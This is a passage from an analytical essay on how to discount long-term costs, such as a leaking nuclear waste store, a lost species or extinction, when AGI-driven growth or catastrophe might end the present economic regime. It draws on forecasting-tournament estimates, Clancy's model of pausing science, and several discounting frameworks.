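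We can compare this effect with the discount rates above by expressing it as a yearly return. If there is a chance q that a bond's owner will be dead or so rich that the money is worthless by the time it pays out in T years, the bond is worth only 1 − q times as much today, and its yearly return has to rise by about −ln(1 − q)/T. With a constant yearly hazard, this increase is almost exactly the hazard rate. So the superforecasters' 0.05% would add about 0.05 percentage points to long-term real rates, and the experts' 0.46% would add about 0.46 points. Clancy's allowances for AGI and extinction would add about 1.7 points if AGI always made money worthless. If it did so only half the time, the AGI part would fall from 1.6 points to about 0.7.

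The real yield on 30-year US government bonds was about 1.5% when the essay appeared, and roughly 2.5% for much of 2025. Economists can explain all of the 2.5% without AI, since the Treasury's figures for time preference and growth give exactly that rate. But they could also assume no time preference and growth of 1.5%, which would leave one percentage point for AI to explain. We therefore can't use bond yields to decide whether 0.05% or 0.46% is the better rate. Yields are more informative about the top of the Open Philanthropy panel's range, 2.94% a year, because if that were right and AGI made money worthless, real yields would exceed 2.9% even if nobody was impatient or expected ordinary growth.

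The rise of about one percentage point in long-term interest rates is not good evidence that investors have come to expect AGI. Government borrowing and central bank policy also move these rates, and nobody can cleanly separate their effects from those of AGI expectations.

The mechanism is also open to doubt. People who expect AI to take their jobs, or who think only owners of capital will share in the boom, may save more, which would push interest rates down. The prospect of a disaster that leaves survivors poor has the same effect, which is why Freeman and Groom subtracted half a percentage point from their discount rate. The market test can therefore detect fear of extinction, but fear of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity might lower rates instead.

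It is also possible that investors haven't thought about the matter. Anyone who expected AGI could in principle borrow at low long-term rates, or bet on bond prices falling, and profit once others agreed, but they might lose money for years first, and few funds can wait that long. Investors read the same news as everyone else, and most of them underestimated AI. Even if they were perfectly informed, much of the question would remain open, since a 30-year bond bought today matures in 2056 and we can infer very little from its price about the 44 years after that.

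## Which costs still count after growth takes off?

A planner who knew the exact chance of explosive growth would still have to decide how much weight to give costs that come after it begins. Using the yearly chance of explosive growth as the discount rate gives those costs no weight. Clancy could accept this for research because he assumed that a pause in science would not affect anyone's wellbeing once the present regime had ended. But if AI makes the world rich in 2060, nuclear waste can still leak in 2100, when people may still live above it.

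Allowing for this takes one more number. Let k be the size of a cost after the change, in wellbeing, as a share of what it would have been without the change. If S is the chance that the change has not come by year t, the weight on a cost in that year is

S + (1 − S)k

Neither Clancy nor the philosophers of climate policy give this formula, but it only averages two cases. The cost counts in full if the change has not come, and k times as much if it has. Clancy's method sets k to 0. If k is 1, the change makes no difference to the cost, so a planner has no reason to discount for it.

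The table shows the weights for a 2% yearly chance of change.

| k | Weight in 2100 | Weight after 300 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

Even a small k matters a great deal over centuries. If a tenth of the cost survives, its weight never falls below 0.1, so after 300 years it is more than forty times what Clancy's method gives.

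The present regime could also end in extinction, which would leave nobody to suffer from a leak, so k has to be an average over the ways the regime could end. The tournament's experts gave a 30.1% chance of it ending by 2100, including 5.1 percentage points for extinction. If a boom would not change the damage from the waste store, the average k is 25/30.1, or 0.83. At the experts' rate of 0.46% a year, 100 units of damage in 2100 would then count as 95 today, compared with 71 under Clancy's method.

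### A lost dollar

For money, the growth term in the Ramsey rule, which HM Treasury calls the "wealth effect", gives an estimate of k. Ten years of 30% annual growth make people 13.8 times as rich (1.3^10). If η is 1, a lost dollar then matters about 7% as much as before. If η is 1.25, as Freeman and Groom recommend, it matters just under 4% as much.

A planner whose ordinary discount rate already allows for growth of 2% a year would count some of this twice. Ordinary growth would have made people 1.22 times as rich over the same decade, so the boom leaves them 11.3 times as rich as they would otherwise have been. If η is 1, k is then about 9%.

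A longer boom brings k closer to zero. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, expect output to grow about as fast as computing power once machines can do all the work. Computing power has historically grown 20% to 30% a year. After 25 years of 30% growth, people would be about 700 times as rich and a lost dollar would matter 0.14% as much. Clancy's method is then nearly right for monetary losses, and the planner can add the yearly chance of a boom to the ordinary discount rate. At 2.5%, the rate implied by the Treasury's figures for time preference and growth, $100 of damage in 2100 counts as about $16 today. Adding the AI experts' 0.37% yearly chance of extreme growth reduces that to about $12.

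The tournament question covered only a single year of 15% growth, which would barely reduce the weight on a money loss. Such a year would leave people 1.15/1.02, or 1.13, times as rich as a normal year would, so k is 0.89. If growth then returned to normal, the AI experts' 25% chance of such a year by 2100 would reduce the weight by less than 3%. That is equivalent to about 0.04% a year, a tenth of the rate from the conversion formula. Some of the experts presumably had longer booms in mind, so the right rate for money losses lies between the two.

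All of this assumes that the people who lose the money share in the boom. Tarsney included equal consumption among the conditions for the growth term, and an AI boom could easily violate it. Suppose half the population gains nothing and the other half becomes 26.6 times as rich, so the average still rises 13.8-fold. If the loss is equally likely to fall on anyone, a lost dollar matters 52% as much as before the boom, compared with 7% if everyone had gained equally. If the loss falls only on the half that gained nothing, a lost dollar matters as much as it did before.

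The loss must also be fixed in dollars. A flood that destroys a tenth of a city's property will destroy 13.8 times as much in dollars if the city is 13.8 times as rich. With η at 1, the larger loss exactly offsets the lower value of each dollar, and k is again 1. With η at 1.25, k is about 0.5. The cost of replacing a particular sea wall might stay fixed in dollars, but the damage the wall prevents would probably grow.

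### Illness and early death

The growth term doesn't apply to costs measured in wellbeing, so getting richer is no reason to care less about an illness. In most economic models it is a reason to care more, because people enjoy a year of life more when they have more money. In Clancy's formula, a decade of 30% growth raises the value of a year of life from 2 units to 2 + ln(13.8), or 4.6, so k is about 2.3.

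How far k exceeds 1 depends on how fast extra income loses value. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) puts the value of a year of life in the United States at around $250,000, about six times average annual consumption per person. If η is 1, this multiple would rise to 8.6 after the boom, a 44% increase in wellbeing terms, so k is 1.44. If η is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling. On a scale where a year of life today is worth 6 units, the ceiling is 7 and the boom would raise the value to 6.9, so k is 1.15. Clancy's k is higher, at 2.3, because Clancy gives a year of life today a lower value relative to income.

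When k is above 1, a more likely boom increases the weight on a later cost. With Clancy's 2% annual chance of a boom and a k of 2.3, an illness in 2100 would count twice as much as the same illness today. Many people would reject the idea that an illness matters more because the patient is rich. They can count every year of life equally, in which case k would differ from 1 only because of changes in medicine.

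Medicine could make k very small, as Parfit allowed when he imagined a future remedy for radiation. But if people live longer, each death also takes away more years of life. Jones considers AI that halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. If such medicine also prevented half the deaths from a leak, each remaining death would take away twice as many years, and the total years lost would not change. If it prevented nine deaths in ten, the total would fall by only four fifths, and k would be 0.2.

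Freeman and Groom advise analysts to convert health into money and, by default, to raise the price of health by about 2% a year, though they want further research to refine that figure. That increase would be much too slow in a decade of 30% annual growth. The price of health would go up by 22% while each dollar lost 93% of its value, so an illness at the end of the decade would count for 9% as much as the same illness at the start. To keep the illness's weight constant, the analyst would have to raise the price of health by 30% a year.

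### A vanished species

Some losses continue for as long as there are people to notice them. The losses from the dam that destroyed an animal's last habitat came to 50 units if a boom ended them (k = 0) and 1,000 units if only human extinction did (k = 1).

*Global evidence on the income elasticity of willingness to pay* (Drupp, Turk and colleagues, 2023) supports a value in between. It uses 735 pairs of figures on income and willingness to pay from 396 studies, which asked people what they would pay for things such as clean water or a protected forest. People whose income was 10% higher would pay about 6% more, an income elasticity of 0.6, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 0.7. The elasticity was lowest for water purification and waste treatment, at about 0.4, and highest for spiritual and religious values, at about 0.9.

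The price of nature relative to other goods then changes each year by

ξ(g_C − g_E)

where ξ is the income elasticity, g_C is the growth rate of ordinary consumption and g_E is the growth rate of the natural good, which is often negative. Drupp and colleagues estimate that this price has been rising by about 1.7% a year. As with health, an analyst can either raise the price or use a lower discount rate.

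If income rises 13.8-fold and the elasticity is 0.6, people would pay 13.8^0.6, or 4.8, times as many dollars to keep the animal. Each dollar would matter 1/13.8 as much to them, so k is 4.8/13.8, or 0.35. It would be 0.21 with an elasticity of 0.4 and 0.77 with an elasticity of 0.9. The growth in conservation spending over the past century is therefore weak evidence that lost species matter more to richer people. Spending would have to rise faster than income to show that, and in these studies it rises more slowly.

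If k is 0.35, the losses from the dam add up to about 380 units. That is well under the 1,000 we get if we ignore the boom's effect on how much people miss the animal, but more than seven times the 50 that Clancy's method would give.

A k of 0.35 may be too low, because the studies mostly compare groups with different incomes in a world that still has plenty of nature, and a boom might use up much of what is left. If it halved the supply of similar natural goods, k would rise to 0.53, and if it cut the supply to about a sixth, k would be roughly 1. If the boom let the population triple, three times as many people would be without the animal, and k would rise from 0.35 to just over 1 even with no loss of other natural goods. On the other hand, people may care less about a species they have never seen, and the surveys can't measure how someone born fifty years after the extinction would feel.

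### Human extinction

Toby Ord pointed out in *The Precipice* that the growth term should not be used to value extinction, because people would lose their lives and not just money. If anything, extinction would be a greater loss for richer people.

A planner can't deal with extinction just by choosing a value for k. A policy that makes extinction more likely also makes it less likely that anyone will be alive after the change, so the planner has to put a value on that later future. Clancy does this in a later part of his report. Once small groups can engineer deadly viruses, a period he calls the "time of perils", each year carries some risk that one of the viruses ends civilization. With a pause, people would face one less year of that risk before the present regime ends. The value of continuing with science instead of pausing becomes

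V₀ − V₀′ = (V_SQ − V_PS) − d_x · (1 − p)/(1 − p(1 − d_x)) · E[V*]

Here V₀ is the total value of the future if science continues as usual, and V₀′ is its value with the pause. V_SQ − V_PS is the gain from a year of science within the present regime, after subtracting deaths from smaller pandemics. d_x is the yearly risk that an engineered pandemic ends civilization, and p is again the yearly chance that the present regime continues. E[V*] is the expected value of everything after that regime ends.

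The fraction in the middle is the chance that humanity survives until the present regime ends. Each year, humanity either leaves the regime, with probability 1 − p, or stays and survives, with probability p(1 − d_x), and faces the same odds the next year. The fraction is the sum of the chances of leaving in the first year, the second year and so on. With p at 0.98, it is 0.99 for the experts' pandemic risk and almost exactly 1 for the superforecasters'. The added term is therefore close to d_x × E[V*], which is one year's risk times the expected value of everything that would have come later.

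(Clancy's algebra should also give a further factor of p in this term, which he seems to have dropped. Including it makes the term 2% smaller and the break-even values below 2% larger.)

### How much would the later future have to be worth?

Nobody can say what E[V*] is, so Clancy asks how large it must be for the extra risk to cancel the benefits of a year of science. He measures it in years of present world wellbeing, where one year is 8 billion people with 2 units of wellbeing each. In one version of his model, the gain within the present regime is worth about 3% of such a year. The superforecasters' estimates imply a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 625,000. Dividing 3% by that risk gives a break-even value of about 19,000 years.

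| Forecasters | Yearly extinction risk | Health model | Break-even value of the later future | Equivalent discount rate on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.00016% | Simplified | 90,964 years | 0.02% |
| Superforecasters | 0.00016% | Realistic | 18,967 years | 0.05% |
| Experts | 0.02286% | Simplified | 472 years | 0.45% |
| Experts | 0.02286% | Realistic | 95 years | 1.4% |

The simplified model assumes that a year of science improves health by the same amount forever. In the realistic model, the improvements shrink as people approach a maximum age of 120, so a smaller later future is enough to outweigh the benefits of science.

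For comparison, in Clancy's model, everything that happens before the regime ends is worth about 94 years of present wellbeing. So with the experts' risk estimates and the realistic health model, faster science does more harm than good if the world after the regime ends is worth slightly more than the world before it.

A boom would make the break-even values easier to reach. In Clancy's formula, a year in which today's population is 13.8 times as rich counts as 2.3 years of present wellbeing. Such a world would have to last 41 years to be worth 95, and about 8,200 years to be worth 18,967. But E[V*] also includes the futures in which AI or a war kills everyone. The tournament's forecasts suggest that extinctions make up about a sixth of the ways out of the present regime according to experts, and about a quarter according to superforecasters. The other futures must therefore be worth more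 for the average to reach break-even. The experts' share raises the required value from 95 to 114, and the superforecasters' share raises it from 18,967 to about 25,000.

Some people would consider even 25,000 years a modest estimate. Ord estimates in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that Earth will stay habitable for roughly a billion years. A 1 in 53,000 chance that humanity lasts that long at today's population and income is enough to reach the 18,967. In Clancy's more extreme example, a one in a trillion chance that people settle the galaxy, multiply a billion-fold and survive for billions of years is by itself worth at least a million years of present wellbeing. He contrasts this with the view of the economist Tyler Cowen, who expects around 10 billion people to live on Earth for centuries but not for 50,000 years. Someone with Cowen's view should worry about the risk that the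 experts estimate, but perhaps not about the one that the superforecasters estimate.

### Discounting the later future

Another way to judge these values is to ask what discount rate would produce them. Clancy assumes that the population stays constant after the change and that income grows by 1% a year from today's level. If each further year gets a weight of ρ times the year before, the later future is worth

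1/(1 − ρ) + 0.005ρ/(1 − ρ)²

years of present wellbeing. The first part is the value of living at today's income and the second is the value of growth. Setting the total to 18,967 gives a ρ of 0.99946, a discount rate of about 0.05% a year. Setting it to 95 gives about 0.986, or 1.4% a year. (Clancy's text prints 0.99526 beside the 1.4%. That number belongs to an earlier version of the report, in which the break-even was 432 years and the rate 0.47%.)

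A planner who discounts the later future at less than the break-even rate should prefer to pause science. That rate is 1.4% if the experts are right about extinction and 0.05% if the superforecasters are right. Clancy compares these figures with Davidson's 0.2% and with 1.1%, the lowest long-run rate in the US government's 2023 guidance on cost-benefit analysis. Both fall between the two break-even rates. He concludes that reasonable views about the distant future favour a pause if the experts are right, but that only an extremely low rate would favour one if the superforecasters are right.

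If we read these rates as yearly chances of extinction after the change, humanity would have an even chance of lasting another 49 years at 1.4% and about 1,300 years at 0.05%. A planner who accepts the experts' estimate of pandemic risk and still wants faster science must therefore be very pessimistic about the world after the change, or have another reason to discount it.

The 0.05% figure is less reliable than it looks, because about 90% of the 18,967 years comes from growth. In the formula, income grows by 1% a year for thousands of years, which would make people about 100 million times as rich as now after 1,850 years. Without growth, the break-even rates would be 0.005% for the superforecasters' risk and 1.05% for the experts'.

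We can compare those lower rates with each group's forecast of extinction from all causes, which is 0.013% a year for superforecasters and 0.08% for experts. If these risks continued after the change and income stopped growing, the later future would be worth about 7,700 years to the superforecasters and 1,250 to the experts. The superforecasters' figure is below both of their break-even values and the experts' is above both of theirs, so Clancy's conclusion still holds, though only narrowly for the superforecasters. If a boom first made people 13.8 times as rich, the superforecasters' 7,700 years would become about 17,700, just below the break-even value of 18,967.

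Science might also make the time of perils safer, for example by producing better vaccines. Clancy calculates that a year's worth of faster science would have to reduce the yearly extinction risk by about 2% to make up for the extra year of danger, because the time of perils lasts about 50 years on average when p is 0.98, and one more year adds 2% to that. He thinks about 0.26% is more realistic, based on how much science has lowered ordinary death rates. That would raise the break-even values by about 17%.

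### When the discount rate cancels out

In some comparisons with extinction, the planner doesn't need a discount rate. Ord's *Robust Longterm Comparisons* describes a technology that might kill everyone immediately but would otherwise multiply everyone's wellbeing by the same factor in every future year. If the technology doubles wellbeing, it doubles the value of the whole future, however much weight each year gets. Accepting a 50% risk of extinction to get it is then exactly as good as going without it. Likewise, if destroying part of the environment lowered wellbeing by 1% in every future year, it would be as bad as a 1% chance of immediate extinction.

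Ord noticed this in Jones's study, where the discount rate drops out of the main model. The result depends instead on η, which measures how quickly extra income loses value. In a second model, Jones asks how large a one-time risk of extinction would be worth taking for AI that raised growth from 2% to 10% a year. The acceptable risk is 35% when η is close to 1, but only 4.9% when η is 2, because wellbeing then has a ceiling and people are already close to it. If the AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risks would rise to 57% and 29%. Growiec and Prettner likewise find that, with a ceiling on wellbeing, society should pay a great deal to prevent extinction by AI, and might do better not to build such AI if the risk can't be eliminated.

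Most policies don't meet Ord's condition. He notes that trading a delay against a lower risk of extinction still requires a discount rate, and Clancy's pause is such a trade. Clancy in effect sets k at 0 for the benefits of a year of science but counts the loss from extinction in full.

This assumption largely decides the result. If a year of science also left people 0.25% richer after the change, Clancy's formula would add 0.0025 units of wellbeing per person each year, or 0.054% of the 4.6 units people would have after a decade of 30% growth. The experts estimate the extra extinction risk at 0.023%. The gain would exceed the risk for any discount rate and any length of the later future, as long as people stayed less than about 7,600 times as rich as today, so there would be no break-even value. But if AI would soon have made the same discoveries anyway, the income gain disappears after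 the change, and the value of the later future matters as much as Clancy says.

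## Does the rate hold after the last year forecast?

The world after the present regime could last thousands of years, but the tournament's forecasts stop in 2100, and most of Clancy's 2% rests on a forecast that stops in 2043. To see how much this matters, suppose the waste store starts leaking in 50 years and never stops, doing 1 unit of damage a year. Suppose also that the damage would end if the present regime ended, as Clancy's method requires. At a yearly rate r, the total damage is worth (1 − r)^50 / r today.

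The table splits that total at 2100, which is year 77 if we count from 2023 as Clancy does.

| Yearly rate | Damage before 2100 | Damage from 2100 on | Total | Share from 2100 on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8 | 11 | 18 | 58% |
| 0.7% | 17 | 83 | 100 | 83% |
| 0.05% | 26 | 1,924 | 1,950 | 99% |

For damage before 2100, the lowest rate gives a present value about three times as high as the highest rate does. For damage after 2100, it is about 180 times as high, and no forecaster was asked about those years. The gap in the evidence is even wider for the 2% rate, because the leak starts in 2073, thirty years after the Open Philanthropy panel's forecast ends.

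Clancy warned against extending the tournament's answers over hundreds of years, and near the end of his report he says he isn't confident that p is constant. He therefore prefers his realistic health model, in which the distant future matters less. In that model, a dollar spent on science does about 60 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000, compared with about 300 times in the simplified model. This works for science because its benefits fade, but the leak does the same damage every year, so the planner can't avoid the question this way.

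### What one forecast leaves open

The tournament's AI experts gave extreme growth a 25% chance by 2100. Forecasters with different views of the timing could all give that answer. One might assume a steady chance of 0.37% a year. Another might think that AI will either transform the economy by about 2060 or run into a lasting obstacle. A third might expect no extreme growth before 2060 because robots and power plants take decades to build.

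| Belief | Yearly chance to 2060 | Yearly chance after 2060 | Weight in 2100 | Weight in 2300 | Total for the leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.37% | 0.37% | 0.75 | 0.36 | 222 |
| Early peak | 0.76% | 0.01% | 0.75 | 0.74 | 7,520 |
| Late start | 0% | 0.72% | 0.75 | 0.18 | 127 |

The forecaster with the early peak is the most worried about the next few decades, but also gives by far the highest total damage from the leak. This forecaster thinks that if the boom hasn't come by 2060, it probably never will, so almost nothing would stop the damage after that.

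### Forecasts for several dates

Asking about more than one date would help to tell these beliefs apart, and the tournament did this for pandemics. Participants gave the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2030, by 2050 and by 2100. If P_a and P_b are the chances by years a and b, the yearly chance between those years is

1 − [(1 − P_b)/(1 − P_a)]^(1/(b − a))

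The fraction in square brackets is the chance of getting from year a to year b without a pandemic, if there was none before a. The experts' median chances of a pandemic were 8% by 2050 and 10.25% by 2100, so the fraction is 0.8975/0.92, or 0.976. That works out to a 0.05% chance of a pandemic per year over those 50 years.

| Period | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–2030 | 0.04% | 0.18% |
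| 2030–2050 | 0.06% | 0.35% |
| 2050–2100 | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The yearly risk that the experts forecast drops after 2050 to a seventh of its earlier level. A planner who had only their forecast for 2100 would calculate a constant risk of 0.14% a year and put the chance of such a pandemic by 2300 at 32%. Continuing the post-2050 rate of 0.05% a year instead gives 19%.

Some of the drop may only reflect a belief that AI will have transformed the world by then. After Clancy's correction for this, the experts' estimate of yearly risk still falls by nearly 70%, from 0.41% to 0.13%. He thinks science might explain the remaining drop, since researchers tend to start studying new dangers quickly. After May 2020, for example, roughly 5% of new academic papers were about covid-19.

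These forecasts are weak evidence. Only 14 biosecurity experts took part, and Clancy notes that most of the changes between periods are small compared with the uncertainty in the medians. He doesn't use the later decline in his own model, where the experts' pandemic risk jumps to about 0.5% a year in the late 2030s and stays there until the regime ends.

We can't do the same for growth, because the superforecasters' median for 2070 was higher than their median for 2100. With those medians, the formula would give a negative yearly chance after 2070.

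### Averaging over possible hazards

A planner who can't decide between discount rates of 0.05% and 2% should average the two discount factors, then find the single rate that gives that average. Economists call this the certainty-equivalent rate. *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (Weitzman, 1998) showed why it is a mistake to average the rates themselves and use 1.025%.

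Suppose each of the two rates has an even chance of being right.

| Years ahead | Weight at 0.05% | Weight at 2% | Average weight | Certainty-equivalent rate | Rate for the next year alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.69% | 0.40% |
| 300 | 0.86 | 0.002 | 0.43 | 0.28% | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | 0.61 | 0.000000002 | 0.30 | 0.12% | 0.05% |

After 300 years the 2% case contributes almost nothing to the average, so from then on the average weight shrinks at close to 0.05% a year. The certainty-equivalent rate falls more slowly because it also covers the early years, when the 2% case still mattered. In the long run, the possibility of a high rate roughly halves the weight but has almost no effect on how fast it shrinks.

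For the leak, the even split gives a total of 984 units, midway between 18 (at 2%) and 1,950 (at 0.05%). Discounting at the average rate, 1.025%, would give 58. A planner who was 90% sure of the 2% rate would still get 211, and more than nine tenths of that would come from the 10% chance that the rate is 0.05%.

Weitzman was writing about interest rates, and he imagined historians a century from now looking back on either a clean, very productive technology that nobody in 1998 had thought of, or a crowded, polluted world where progress had disappointed everyone. He pointed out that the return on capital would be very different in the two cases. Economists later argued about whether he should have averaged present values, since averaging future values gives a rate that rises over time instead of falling, but I see no such puzzle for hazards.

 

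The average weight is simply the probability that the present regime is still going, and there is only one way to calculate that.

The argument requires the hazard to be persistent. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000), which used two centuries of American interest rates to measure the effect, found that uncertainty justifies lower rates in the distant future only when it is persistent. If a coin toss set the hazard at either 0.05% or 2% anew each year, the right rate would stay at 1.025% forever. Weitzman similarly concedes that if low rates last for a very long time but eventually end, they justify a low rate for the coming centuries but not for the millennia after that.

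### Hyperbolic discounting

In the same year, Peter Sozou worked out what happens with a whole range of possible hazards instead of two. As *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) explains, he assumed that any hazard is possible but that higher ones are exponentially less likely. If the average hazard is k, the weight on year t is then

1/(1 + kt)

This is the hyperbolic discount function, which psychologists use to describe impatience in people and animals. Someone who discounts this way may take a small reward today over a larger one next month, yet choose the larger one if both are years away. Sozou's result makes that reversal, which many economists treat as irrational, a sensible response to not knowing how risky it is to wait.

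With an average hazard of 2%, the weight is 0.39 after 77 years, 0.14 after 300 and 0.05 after 1,000. These weights fall so slowly that the leak's total is infinite. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, give a more general formula:

(1 + kt/n)^(−n)

A higher n means the planner's beliefs are more tightly bunched around the average. Sozou's case is n = 1, and as n grows the formula approaches an ordinary constant rate. The leak's total is about 67 units when n is 2, compared with 18 at a constant 2% and infinity when n is 1. Yet the weights in 2100 are 0.32 for n = 2 and 0.39 for n = 1, a gap much too small to detect with today's forecasts. The total depends on how much probability the planner gives to hazards very close to zero, and a tournament whose forecasts end in 2100 provides almost no evidence about that.

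### What quiet decades would show

A planner who doesn't know the hazard can learn about it by waiting. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) applies Bayes' rule to this problem. Under Sozou's assumption, if the expected hazard starts at 2%, it is 1/(50 + t) after t years without the event. It falls to 1.4% after 20 years, 1% after 50 and 0.5% after 150.

The hyperbolic formula uses these same numbers for distant years. A planner today who applies a rate of 1% to the fiftieth year is anticipating what people will believe by then if nothing has happened. If people reach that year still in the present regime and update correctly, they will agree with the rate and have no reason to change the plan.

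The three years since 2023 without a transformation are too few to change the estimate much. Someone who in 2023 thought annual chances of 0.05% and 2% equally likely should, on that evidence alone, have lowered the probability of the 2% figure only to about 48.5%. The progress in AI over those years is much stronger evidence, and it favors the 2% figure.

Quiet years are also poor evidence about a danger that is still building up. Twenty years of ordinary growth would be strong evidence that AGI can't cause a boom if cheap AGI had been everywhere during that time, but only weak evidence if AGI didn't yet exist.

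### The view from 10,000 years ago

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, objected to constant rates after reading an early version of Clancy's report, which gave a break-even rate of 0.47%. People 10,000 years ago who used that rate would have given our civilization less than a billionth of a billionth of the weight they gave their own. By that reasoning, Habryka concluded, they should have traded our existence for a slightly better meal or one more second of one person's life.

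The arithmetic supports him. At 0.47%, a year in the lives of today's 8 billion people would have counted for about a thousandth of a second of one life back then. Everything from now on, with the population held at 8 billion, would have counted for about a fifth of a second, and at 2% for far less. At the superforecasters' 0.05%, though, our civilization would have kept about 0.7% of its weight. Because a thousand times as many people are alive today as were then, it would still have mattered a great deal.

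One reply is that nobody 10,000 years ago faced such a choice, because nobody then could have wiped out humanity or saved it by skipping lunch. The nearest equivalent was a priest asking people to give up lunch to please a god, and they would have been right to refuse. Even if a time traveller had warned them that farming would lead to nuclear weapons, going hungry might only have delayed the weapons by a few centuries.

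This explains why those people had little reason to act on our behalf, but it doesn't justify the constant rate. They had almost no chance of affecting us, and a planner should count that chance directly rather than through the discount rate. If a tribe had somehow had the power to end humanity, the effect on us would have been highly predictable.

Another defence of a constant rate is that it allows for uncertainty about a choice's effects, which grows with time. This seems right for most choices, but it doesn't apply to whether humanity survives. A hunter deciding where to camp couldn't have known whether the choice would make the people of 2026 better or worse off, and farming and industry have since ended every trend the hunter could have relied on. But the hunter could have known that if humans died out, there would be no people in 2026.

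Habryka suggested that a rate of 1% for the next few years, 0.1% for the next few hundred and 0.01% for the next few thousand wouldn't seem crazy to him. If we take the first two periods as 10 and 300 years, and keep 0.01% after that, a cost 10,000 years away has a weight of about 0.25, and the leak's total is about 6,900 units. His numbers are guesses, but they decline over time much as the rates from Weitzman's averaging do.

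### Events that cancel a policy's effects

The philosopher Christian Tarsney, whose doubts about discounting climate damage came up earlier, has also studied whether anyone can predictably change the very distant future. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* tests the claim that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions affect the very long run. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* describes his main comparison, in which a donor can either spend $1 million on public health in poor countries and expect to add 10,000 years of healthy life, or spend it on pandemic research in the hope of preventing an existential catastrophe.

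The research has huge benefits only if the difference it makes lasts. Tarsney calls events that would end that difference "exogenous nullifying events". A negative event destroys civilization later anyway, so preventing the pandemic adds only some extra centuries. A positive event repairs the loss, for instance if another intelligent species evolves after humans die out. After either kind of event, the world is the same whatever the donor did.

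If such events have a constant yearly chance r, the weight on year t is (1 − r)^t, as in Clancy's model. But Tarsney counts fewer kinds of events. An economic boom ends Clancy's regime, yet it wouldn't cancel the benefit of having prevented extinction, so r shouldn't include the chance of a boom. For a policy that prevents extinction, r should be much lower than 2%.

The value of r matters even more if civilization keeps growing. With a stable population, the total value of the future is proportional to 1/r, so cutting r from 2% to 0.05% multiplies it by 40. If people spread through space in all directions at a steady speed, the volume they occupy grows with the cube of time, and the total value is roughly proportional to 1/r^4. The same cut then multiplies it by about 2.6 million. Even if a planner gave 0.05% only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right, nearly all of the expected value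 would come from that case.

In a talk on the paper, Tarsney said the case for focusing on the distant future mostly survives in his model but may depend on very small probabilities of astronomical payoffs. Better forecasts wouldn't settle the dispute over whether anyone should act on such probabilities.

### Locked-in values

Some people expect the distant future to become predictable again because they think a society with advanced AI could fix its values or institutions permanently, for example by having AI systems enforce a treaty for as long as the machines last. A planner who agreed might use a 2% rate until this "lock-in" and zero afterwards. If lock-in came in 100 years, the weight on later costs would fall to 0.13 and stay there.

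Sceptics find lock-in too speculative to plan around and expect the world in a billion years to be harder to predict than the world in a thousand. Some doubt about lock-in is enough to lower the total, but the total is small only if lock-in is very unlikely. If there is a 10% chance of lock-in after a century, costs in every later year keep a weight of at least 0.013, so a leak of 1 unit a year adds up to about 13,000 units over a million years.

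This calculation is too generous for the waste store, since a society stable enough to keep its laws for a million years could presumably fix a leak. Lock-in matters more for policies that shape the values or institutions being locked in. A constitution might last indefinitely if it is still in force at lock-in, but it would have no lasting effect if a revolution overthrew it ten years earlier.

### Will the risk of extinction ever fall?

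The philosopher David Thorstad argues that extinction risk is a serious problem for people who give most weight to the distant future. If the risk stays at 0.1% a year, humanity can expect to last about another 1,000 years, and if it survives this century's dangers, it will still face the next century's. The usual answer is that the present is especially dangerous and the risk will later become very small. Thorstad replies that people who say this have mostly asserted it without much defence.

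*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, argues that a constant extinction risk gives implausible results over long periods. At Stern's 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving a century, which sounds plausible, but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years, which sounds much too low. The critique attributes this to the assumption that every risk repeats. Nuclear war could happen in any year for as long as the weapons exist, but the arrival of superintelligent AI is more like a one-time risk, and if humanity survives it, much of the danger may be over. Such AI may also prove impossible to build, in which case that danger never existed.

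According to the critique, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng also thought Stern's figure was at least ten times too high. If 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely to be right, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 18%, compared with one in 22,000 with 0.1% alone. This argument uses Weitzman's averaging again, and it is the strongest in the critique because it doesn't require an explanation of how the world becomes safe.

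The critique also puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5% or 10%. When a reader asked why it wasn't 0.5% or 50%, the reply was that the figure was just a subjective judgement. That is honest, but it doesn't answer Thorstad's complaint about missing arguments.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin their economic argument by showing that humanity can avoid catastrophe forever only if the yearly hazards over all future time have a finite sum. The sum is infinite for any constant hazard, however small. If the hazard instead starts at 0.1% a year and halves every 500 years, the sum is finite, and there is a 49% chance that the catastrophe never happens.

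They then explain why the hazard might fall. In their model it is proportional to

A^α · x^β

where A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that society keeps instead of giving it up for safety. Take α = 1 and β = 2. If technology improves tenfold and society gives up nothing, the hazard rises tenfold. If society cuts x from 1 to 0.2, the hazard is 10 × 0.04, or 40% of what it was, and people still consume twice as much as before. Poor societies accept the danger because they need the extra consumption. Rich ones have less use for it and more to lose, so the hazard can rise for a time and then fall.

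This answers the objection that nobody has given a reason, but the reason depends on governments choosing well. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume a planner who weighs consumption against safety for the whole world. Real governments compete, and each may prefer that the others pay for safety. The result also requires the value of extra consumption to fall quickly enough as people get richer.

### Counting change instead of years

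In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, the annual risk depends on the level of technology, not the date. Suppose humanity has to pass through a stretch of technology that carries a 1% risk a year. The total risk is 39% if that takes 50 years, and 22% if progress is twice as fast and it takes 25. Stopping halfway would be worst, because the 1% annual risk would then continue forever.

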